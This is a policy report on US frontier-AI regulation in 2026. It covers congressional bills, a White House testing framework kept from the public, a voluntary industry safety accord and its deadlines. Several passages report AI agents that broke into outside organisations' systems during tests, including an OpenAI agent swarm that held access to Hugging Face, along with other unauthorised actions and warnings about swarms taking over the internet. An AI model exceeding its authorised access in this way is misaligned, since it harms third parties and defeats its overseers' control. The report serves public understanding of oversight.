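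The act would cause less delay than a licensing system. Large developers would have to register and pay a fee, but they would not need an auditor's approval before releasing a model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that private auditors would have more expertise and capacity than the government, leaving Commerce to license them and step in only when a catastrophe was imminent. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network makes a similar argument for the Kill Switch Act: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Customers may trust a model more if someone can stop it, but they may also hesitate to build a product around a model that the government can switch off overnight.

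It is also unclear whether the audits would be any good. At a conference on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said that lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, raised the conflict of interest in letting companies choose and pay their own auditors.

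The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their own auditors. Auditors would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and Commerce could revoke the licence of one that missed serious weaknesses. But the bill would protect licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a disaster involving a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct. This might persuade more firms to enter a new and risky business, but it would also greatly reduce the damages a careless auditor might have to pay.

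The assessments also might not begin until about 18 months after the bill became law, even if Commerce met its deadline. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable auditor got its licence, very large developers would have up to a year to begin the assessments.

### Overriding state laws

The Kill Switch Act leaves state AI laws alone, apart from exempting companies' confidential submissions from state disclosure rules. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, set terms for their own purchases and apply general laws. The bill does not define "new", so its effect on states' existing rules for frontier developers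 could be disputed.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft's three-year limit. Fiefia attacked that provision at the December conference, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His objection applies even more strongly to the bill as introduced, which has no time limit. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have Washington handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The FRONTIER Act divides the subject in a fairly similar way, although Fiefia's own proposal in Utah would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

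Schruers argued for one standard because differing rules are hardest on small companies, some of which might withdraw from a state. This argument is stronger for laws covering ordinary online services than for the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties, which fall on companies spending billions. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. A policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that supports both state and federal legislation, wrote in Fortune (2026) that a federal framework would provide needed "statutory clarity".

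In June, the administration was negotiating to support federal online safety laws, including age verification, in return for a block on state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. Butler's group replied that the commission had no such power.

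The Justice Department had also gone to court over Colorado's law, though Levy had found no sign of the administration suing a state. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the law in May, before a court ruled on the case.

### What the companies want

OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment on the Kill Switch Act, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Anthropic had already gone further than its competitors in asking for such a government power. Its co-founder Jack Clark said in June that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, with their written findings and hearings, look closer to the statutory process Anthropic requested in June than the Kill Switch Act does.

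OpenAI's position is less definite. It endorsed the July petition but had objected in June to permanent government review of releases. The FRONTIER Act's audits could fit both positions because they do not require government approval for each release.

Google's position is less clear. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer signed the petition, but as an individual. CCIA, a trade group that has long included Google, wants a single national standard but does not necessarily speak for every member.

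Companies that publish open-weight models have a particular reason to worry about rules that rely on recalling a model. The statements their executives signed that summer clearly favor keeping open release legal, but do not show what the executives think about outside audits or incident reports.

### Progress to December 2026

The agreement was among a few Republicans and Democrats, not between their parties. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat had undercut the June draft and that Democrats were split between compromise and sweeping regulation. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill was narrower, but the dispute over state laws remained.

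On 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by 17 September. The House passed a bill that week on how utilities charge data centres for electricity. Lieu said in August that he wanted the Kill Switch Act passed by the end of the year.

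Moran had also introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act. It would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches or safety incidents, and Commerce would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones.

Senators' proposals put more emphasis on testing before release. Besides Mark Warner's plan for NSA testing, there was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced earlier by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would make developers submit their most powerful models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says participation would be compulsory above a set level of computing power. The bill would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act's audits, because developers could not release a model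 before it had gone through the government's tests.

Democrats won the majority in the November elections, which changed the prospects for the House bills. Lieu sits on the party's panel that had been choosing AI policies to take up if it won. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep those that are more protective. That answers Butler's main objection but gives up much of the uniformity that Schruers wants. Someone would also have to decide which state laws counted as more protective.

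The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December. Any bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new House. The bills would then have to pass both chambers and get either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

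## August 2026: a testing framework kept from the public

On Monday 3 August, five days after Trump said he was looking at controls, a White House official announced that the voluntary testing framework was complete. This was the first government step on American AI models after the remark, but the remark did not cause it. The June order had already set a deadline of 1 August, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sent edits to a draft in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

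### The meeting on 4 August

The next day, the Office of the National Cyber Director went through the framework with company staff at the White House. More than ten companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was leading the work jointly with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and no single department was in charge of dealing with the developers.

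Some smaller companies attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). But *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions.

Officials told the companies they would not publish the framework, although they planned to promote it at a public event later that month, Semafor reported. They also did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. People who had attended were still working largely from memory in September, according to Axios.

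The text may not have been final. The White House had called it complete, but Forlini writes that the companies were reviewing a "current draft", and Mitchell reports that some in the industry saw it as a document that would change with the technology. Two people familiar with the meeting also told her that some in the industry felt officials had given little guidance on how the process would work.

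### What is known about the contents

Everything known about the framework comes from the June order or from unnamed people who attended the meeting or heard about it. Axios reported their accounts in the most detail. The accounts agree on the main points, but this is only moderate evidence that they are accurate, since the same few people may have talked to several reporters.

| Subject | Reported | Unknown |
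|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | How officials define either condition |
| Hacking threshold | A classified test sets it | The tasks, the score and which models have crossed it |
| Review period | Up to 30 days before release, using a version close to launch | What happens if reviewers find a serious problem |
| Reviewers | Officials from several agencies | Who has the final word |
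| Security | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Whether the limits apply to the developer's own staff |
| Trusted partners | Selected organisations get early access | Which ones, and whether foreign governments qualify |

The reported definition of a covered model is looser than the one in the June order, which relies on the hacking test and gives the decision to the NSA director. The two could be consistent if officials use the test to judge national security risk. But one of Axios' sources said in September that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". OpenAI and Anthropic probably do know what the government means, but a company whose best model is six months behind theirs may not.

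In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) takes the limit on employees' access to mean that a developer's own staff could make only restricted use of a model while the government reviewed it. That would be unusual, because most proposals for overseeing AI have ignored companies' internal use of unreleased models. However, the June order asked for rules against insider threats to cover the period when the government has access, so the limit may be meant for government employees. Even on Nolan's reading, the limit would last no more than 30 days, at the end of a model's development.

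Axios found that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models cause before release. The omission is surprising because officials finished the document less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face incident. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

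### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same, citing three people familiar with the policy. According to Mitchell, officials told the companies they might add open models later.

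There are practical reasons for the exemption. Open models were still less capable than the best closed ones, and many of the strongest open models came from Chinese developers, who would not volunteer for an American security review. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese models in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The government can restrict those models in other ways, such as by putting their developers on a trade blacklist.

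The exemption is harder to justify on security grounds for American open models. Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published, so a review before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the administration was more afraid of a few closed developers dominating the market than of Chinese competition.

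Nolan reports that the exemption worried some open developers. They did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to, and they feared customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

### The arguments over secrecy

The June order classifies the hacking test and the threshold but not the framework, as Constantin (2026) also notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. An official admitted to Axios that the framework was not classified, but said the government was not obliged to "broadcast" everything unclassified.

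There is a good case for keeping the test secret. A published set of hacking tasks would show foreign intelligence services which weaknesses worry the US government most, and a published threshold would give their own developers a target. An American company that wanted to avoid review could train a model to score just below the threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who opposed the secrecy, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

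Mitchell's sources defended withholding the rest by citing national security and saying the document was still evolving. National security may justify hiding exactly how the government stores a model, since a thief could use those details. It is a much less convincing reason to hide which office receives the model or how a company can object to a decision. As for the document still evolving, agencies often publish guidance and revise it later.

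Secrecy could also undermine the framework, which is voluntary. People in the industry told Semafor that companies outside the meeting might not join because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports the related complaint that only the largest developers know the rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

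On 9 September, 28 groups asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security. They asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, partly because Congress was trying to write its own rules for frontier models without having seen the administration's. The signers ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that favours small government, to the consumer group Public Citizen. Their agreement is more persuasive because they disagree about how much regulation AI needs.

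Officials had already told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on the models it tested while agencies carried out Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Some critics sought the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a request in early August, arguing that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in early September to enforce its own request, which also covered the legal authority behind the framework.

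### The letter from five senators

Five Democratic senators had sent a broader set of questions on 3 August, the day before the meeting. Kirsten Gillibrand led the letter, which Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly also signed. The senators wrote to six senior officials, including Bessent, Lutnick and Cairncross, and gave them 30 days to answer nine questions in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

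The senators asked how the government decides a model is dangerous enough to restrict, which officials decide, and how a company can appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an ability that creates an unacceptable risk, the point in dispute when Commerce forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. Finally, they asked what law allows officials to informally ask a developer to change a model while mentioning a possible export control, and whether anyone keeps a record of such requests.

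The letter mainly argued that unpredictable restrictions make American models less attractive, because a customer who might lose access overnight could choose a Chinese model instead. But it also cited the Hugging Face incident and said the government "cannot be passive".

The evidence for that is mixed. The senators noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after Commerce forced Anthropic's models offline on 12 June, but the rise could have had other causes. They also noted that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July intrusion. Safety filters on American models were the obstacle, and the letter does not show that government pressure had made them stricter. Still, the senators' basic point about predictability does not depend on either example.

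### Whether the framework has been released or used

The senators' deadline fell in early September. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not published the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

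It is less certain whether officials have used the framework. On 9 September, a White House official told Axios that the administration was still working with the industry "on the implementation of the framework", which suggests that the process was not fully running five weeks after the framework was completed. By then, OpenAI had released Astra, an obvious candidate for review because it was the company's first model to reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk on OpenAI's own scale.

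Because the framework's text is not public, outsiders cannot tell whether a government test of Astra or any later model is done under the framework or under the informal arrangements it was meant to replace. Developers were already showing models to the government before the framework existed. Google said on 21 July that it had done so with a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber, and Semafor reported before the August meeting that the framework would probably mirror these existing evaluations.

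### More incidents and criticism from both parties

Anthropic had added to the pressure on 30 July, the day after Trump's remark. After OpenAI's admission, it checked more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). CBS News reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 10 September.

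A setup error had given the models live internet access in the first three cases, although Faegre Drinker describes them as escapes from a test environment. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. A model that believes its targets are imaginary has less reason to hold back, so these cases are weaker evidence than OpenAI's that models are willing to break rules. They reflect no better on the company's supervision, because Anthropic found the break-ins only when it reviewed its records.

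Other disclosures followed within days. Meta said that one of its models had breached another company's systems after a similar setup error by an outside testing firm. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that in its own tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. OpenAI reported two more security breaches a few hours after the White House meeting ended.

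Critics in both parties thought the government had done too little. Steve Bannon, who signed the May letter asking for mandatory testing, said there was "too cozy a relationship" between the companies and government staff. He wanted at least a rudimentary regulator. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, called Trump "AWOL" and accused him of focusing on blocking state AI laws. *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*, a Reuters story republished by The Jerusalem Post, includes both comments and reports that technology companies and their executives gave more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and an allied political committee. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the committee $25 million in 2025.

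Donations that large probably help a company get officials to listen, but they don't fully explain the policy. The administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 despite Brockman's gift. In late July, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for an independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made the opposite complaint, telling Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Jessica Ji, an analyst at the think tank CSET, also doubted that the system was voluntary in practice. She told Gao that a company could not realistically refuse to cooperate once the White House saw its model as a national security risk. Bannon and Thierer could both be right, since a process without clear rules can be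 lenient towards one company and harsh towards another.

Trump showed little interest in replacing the testing framework with legislation. He told Punchbowl News that Congress wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business", according to PYMNTS's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls* (2026), which reported on the interview on 8 August, ten days after his remark about controls.

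### Proposals for an independent regulator

Two related proposals would have taken model testing away from White House officials. Both predate OpenAI's admission of 21 July, so neither was a response to the incident or to Trump's remark.

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body led by the United States to test frontier models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The new body would look for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception, a much wider range than the hacking test in Trump's order. Testing could be voluntary at first and later become a condition for releasing a model in the United States. Hassabis cited the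 emergency restrictions on Anthropic's models as a reason for predictable procedures and expert review.

Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator, also resembling FINRA, that would report to the SEC. A White House official said the administration was considering several proposals. Such a regulator would have been a considerable change, because in March the White House had advised Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. A private, industry-funded organisation might have been easier to reconcile with that advice than a government agency.

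Such a body could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, and it would be less exposed to a president's likes and dislikes than a cabinet secretary. Its main drawback is that it would depend on money from the companies it supervised. The largest developers would provide most of the money and probably most of the expertise, so smaller companies might repeat the complaint they made about the August meeting.

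The administration chose instead to have officials from several agencies do the framework's reviews. Hassabis had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive by 6 August, but Google still had a similar but milder plan. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, had proposed that an independent body under federal oversight verify voluntary safety audits. FINRA's power over brokers comes from federal securities law, and a regulator with the same power over AI developers would almost certainly need its own statute. Congress had not passed one by early December.

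## September to December 2026: guardrails rejected, a voluntary accord signed

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Trump rejected new guardrails two days later. But on 29 September he signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with Amodei and five other executives, and in December the companies set dates for carrying it out.

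### Amodei's essay and Altman's reply

*Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Boak, 2026) reports that Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and a large group of OpenAI's agents, working together as a swarm, had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be "capable of taking over the entire internet". He thought the damage without guardrails could reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

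Amodei was describing what might become possible in a period that starts in March 2027, so in December it was too early to say whether he was right. His timescale has some support from a February estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that AI hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, AI hacking ability would reach about two and a half to six times its September level during the period he named.

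But the July agents got into one company's systems and kept their access for about two days. Taking over the internet would mean doing the same to a huge number of separately defended networks, many of whose owners would have their own AI tools. An attack on a small fraction of those networks would still be a disaster, so the case for slowing down doesn't depend on the most extreme version of the forecast.

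Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei in a post that weekend. He wrote that the benefits of pacing would well outweigh its drawbacks and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He wanted the government's help with international coordination. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, also called for giving safety measures time to catch up.

This went further than the July petition, which had asked only for the option of slowing down. Boak describes all three men as wanting more government oversight, but the help Altman asked for in the post was narrower, since a government can coordinate with other countries without regulating OpenAI.

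### Trump's answer of 14 September

Trump replied on social media on 14 September, less than seven weeks after saying he was looking at controls. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country had one. He said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He was probably referring to the June export order or the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

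The boast implies an argument for discretion over rules. A president can act overnight, and rules written for this year's models may not suit next year's. But this approach relies on the judgement of the current president and his successors, and on the government finding out about problems in time. In July, OpenAI did not realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after the break-in was over, so no president could have stepped in. When officials did use their discretion in June, Commerce withdrew its order after 18 days.

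Trump also wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. This was the weakest part of his answer, because those calling for a slowdown included the heads of companies that would have to slow down.

He made a better point about the economy in another post: "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" Boak notes that AI investment accounted for a large share of American growth in Trump's second term. Share prices slipped that morning as investors considered that spending on chips and data centres might fall. A slowdown would certainly have a cost, but one morning's trading is poor evidence of how large it would be in the long term.

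Vice President JD Vance told reporters that Americans shouldn't be "scared of anything" about AI, and that the administration wanted to regulate it smartly. He found it odd that so many frontier companies were begging the government to regulate them, and thought it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". His suspicion is reasonable. Large companies can afford compliance costs that would put a small competitor out of business, and smaller developers had just complained about being left out of the August testing framework. But this motive explains a request for complicated rules better than a request to slow down, since a slowdown would mainly affect the leading companies.

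Democrats saw a political opportunity before the November elections. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, compared the situation to driving on a dark, wet road with the headlights off, and accused Trump of nodding off.

### Huang, Zuckerberg and a proposed standards body

The industry was divided too. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed that each company was responsible for the safety of its own products. Huang later told reporters, "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety."

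Making each company responsible is attractive because its engineers know their models best and can fix them fastest. It works less well when a mistake harms someone else. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that went wrong and had no say in how OpenAI ran it. Huang's broader claim is true of some safety work, such as making agents follow instructions more reliably, which customers also want. It is harder to apply to a decision to pause training for months.

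In mid-September, CNN reported that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a shared body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) notes that these talks began before Amodei's essay and grew out of the proposal Demis Hassabis made in July. By mid-September, OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER Act, which made its position on outside audits much clearer than it had been in the summer.

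Two weeks later, the plan had a name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says that the three companies had first wanted federal oversight but now reportedly planned to set up the body themselves. Like Hassabis's version, it would be modeled on FINRA, but without a federal law behind it, it could bind only the companies that chose to join.

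### What the companies signed on 29 September

Trump had lunch with more than a dozen technology executives at the White House on Tuesday 29 September. That night he posted the resulting accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on his social media site, Truth Social. Its premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

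Trump signed the accord with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch but did not sign. Two weeks earlier, Microsoft had published its own code of conduct on keeping AI under human control.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit to four steps, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* sets out in full:

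- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. They should also prevent models from hacking or getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** The company gives a team of its own staff the authority to check that the controls and monitoring work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
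- **An outside auditor.** An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same safeguards.
- **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of reviewers, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and share good practice.

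The accord's first step covers training as well as release, so it is broader than Executive Order 14409, and the clause about unintended hacking seems to respond to the events of July. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards have to cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. The accord moves in that direction, at least on paper.

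The second and fourth steps address a problem that became more visible on the day of the signing, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face incident. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises the report, which drew on company emails and described executives pressing for faster testing without adequate security checks. A safety team that could report directly to the board might have got those concerns heard, if the directors were willing to overrule the executives.

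The accord resembles the system American public companies have long used for their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. But it has no equivalent of the published standards financial auditors follow, the regulator that inspects them, or the prison sentences executives can face for knowingly certifying false accounts.

The accord also does nothing to slow AI development, although Amodei had asked for a slowdown 17 days earlier. In that respect it is closer to the position of Huang and Zuckerberg. Amodei signed, saying that "the technology has very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he emphasised the layers of auditing and said that boards would review the auditors' reports independently.

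Outside opinion on the accord was mixed. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered it in many ways a positive step that left other questions open. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it tried to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that drives unsafe decisions.

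Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The companies therefore have less to change, and the accord probably has less effect. It could still improve practices at a company that had done less than its competitors, and it makes all six accountable for the same list of steps.

### What happens if a company breaks the accord

A company that ignores the accord faces no set penalty, and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* also includes the phrase "almost like a constitution" in its headline, which overstates the accord's force because a constitution has courts to interpret it.

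House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, referred to "consequences" for companies that fell short. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted that this left open how anyone would enforce the accord. Trump said that the country automatically had regulation through the Justice Department and the FBI, and that when people used models for harm, "we are going to nab them." But those agencies investigate crimes, and a company that delayed hiring an auditor would not be committing one.

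Trump also said it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into these models because they are so complex. METR and Redwood Research had this difficulty at OpenAI, where the investigators had to rely on AI to read most of the records. Yet the accord calls for outsiders to do this work. If it is so hard, the auditors will need a lot of time and very good access, and the four steps guarantee neither.

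Some indirect pressure is possible. The press can report that a company has broken its word, and agencies can buy from its competitors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has brought cases over broken privacy promises. It might also bring a case over a broken safety promise, although it would have to show that the promise misled customers. Duball notes that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that could deal with bad actors.

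Civil suits are a more immediate risk for the companies than anything in the accord. A class action in San Francisco accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face incident and argues that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic's share prospectus warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and says it is unclear which laws apply. A court can order a company to pay even though the law on autonomous agents is unsettled.

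The accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later, but there was little sign of this happening soon. Earlier on the day he signed, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" the technology's growth. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposed. Johnson promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel", but also said that technical progress had made the House's earlier AI report obsolete and that consensus was elusive.

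### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

At the signing, Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to lead them within days. He did so on Sunday 4 October, CBS News reports in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force's name comes from his preferred term for AI. Ruberry (2026) writes in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC would head the group.

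The director, Jay Clayton, chairs the group. He ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows how financial auditing works. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor are vice chairs. Ferguson's appointment links the group to the FTC, which Trump had left out on 29 September and which is probably the agency best placed to treat a broken promise as deception. The leaders are all government officials, so the companies are at least not supervising themselves at this level.

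The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the voluntary accord gives the task force no power to fine a company that stays silent, so the instruction falls well short of a legal duty to report. If the 120-day clock started when the charter was adopted, it runs out in mid-February 2027.

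The accord had no dates in it. The task force's leaders and the six companies agreed on some on Thursday 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal safety monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
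| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These are the first commitments under the accord where an outsider could tell if a company failed to comply. They remain voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as still calling the accord "nonbinding".

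The order of the dates limits how much the commitments can achieve at first. A company could hire its auditor a month before it had any minimum standards to audit against. The board committee's first review is due by the same day as the standards, so the directors may have very little evidence of compliance. The companies also promise only to "aim" for that meeting. The timetable sets no date for finishing an audit and does not require the companies to publish the results.

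More than two months after the signing, the companies were still promising to hire auditors, and the accord had produced no audit findings to judge it by.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then give them a good report. An auditor could also agree to a narrow assignment that left out the biggest risks, and customers might take the result as approval of the whole system. Two companies could therefore both keep their promise with audits of very different quality.

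Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter qualifications would probably bring it business. Her objection is still correct, judging by the published text. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and submit to independent review. She also argues that the work needs both engineers who understand how models behave and auditors used to testing a company's controls. Few firms are likely to have enough of both, and six large developers will be looking for such firms in the same month.

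### Whether self-policing was working

By the time of the accord, AI companies had reported what Kinnard calls "mounting examples" of agents going rogue. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 10 September, and OpenAI wrote that month about how its misaligned models had affected other organisations.

The best evidence for self-policing is that the companies published these cases. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching its own test records, and outsiders might never have connected them with a particular model. Both companies published their cases while the press, Congress and at least one group of lawyers were looking for reasons to criticise them.

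On 28 September, the day before the accord, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. "We are pacing our ..." Altman said on television the next day. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from research to public release, with a section on responding to and disclosing incidents.

Compulsory reporting with heavy penalties might make companies less candid, because a company that expects a fine for every incident has a reason not to search its old records carefully.

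The main evidence against self-policing is how long disclosure took. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by 26 May, but the company did not publish its full account until 26 August. The public learned of the ignored staff concerns from The New York Times, and Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's admission. Delay matters most to the victims of a break-in, who need to change passwords and check their systems within days. A well-written report months later helps them much less than it helps researchers.

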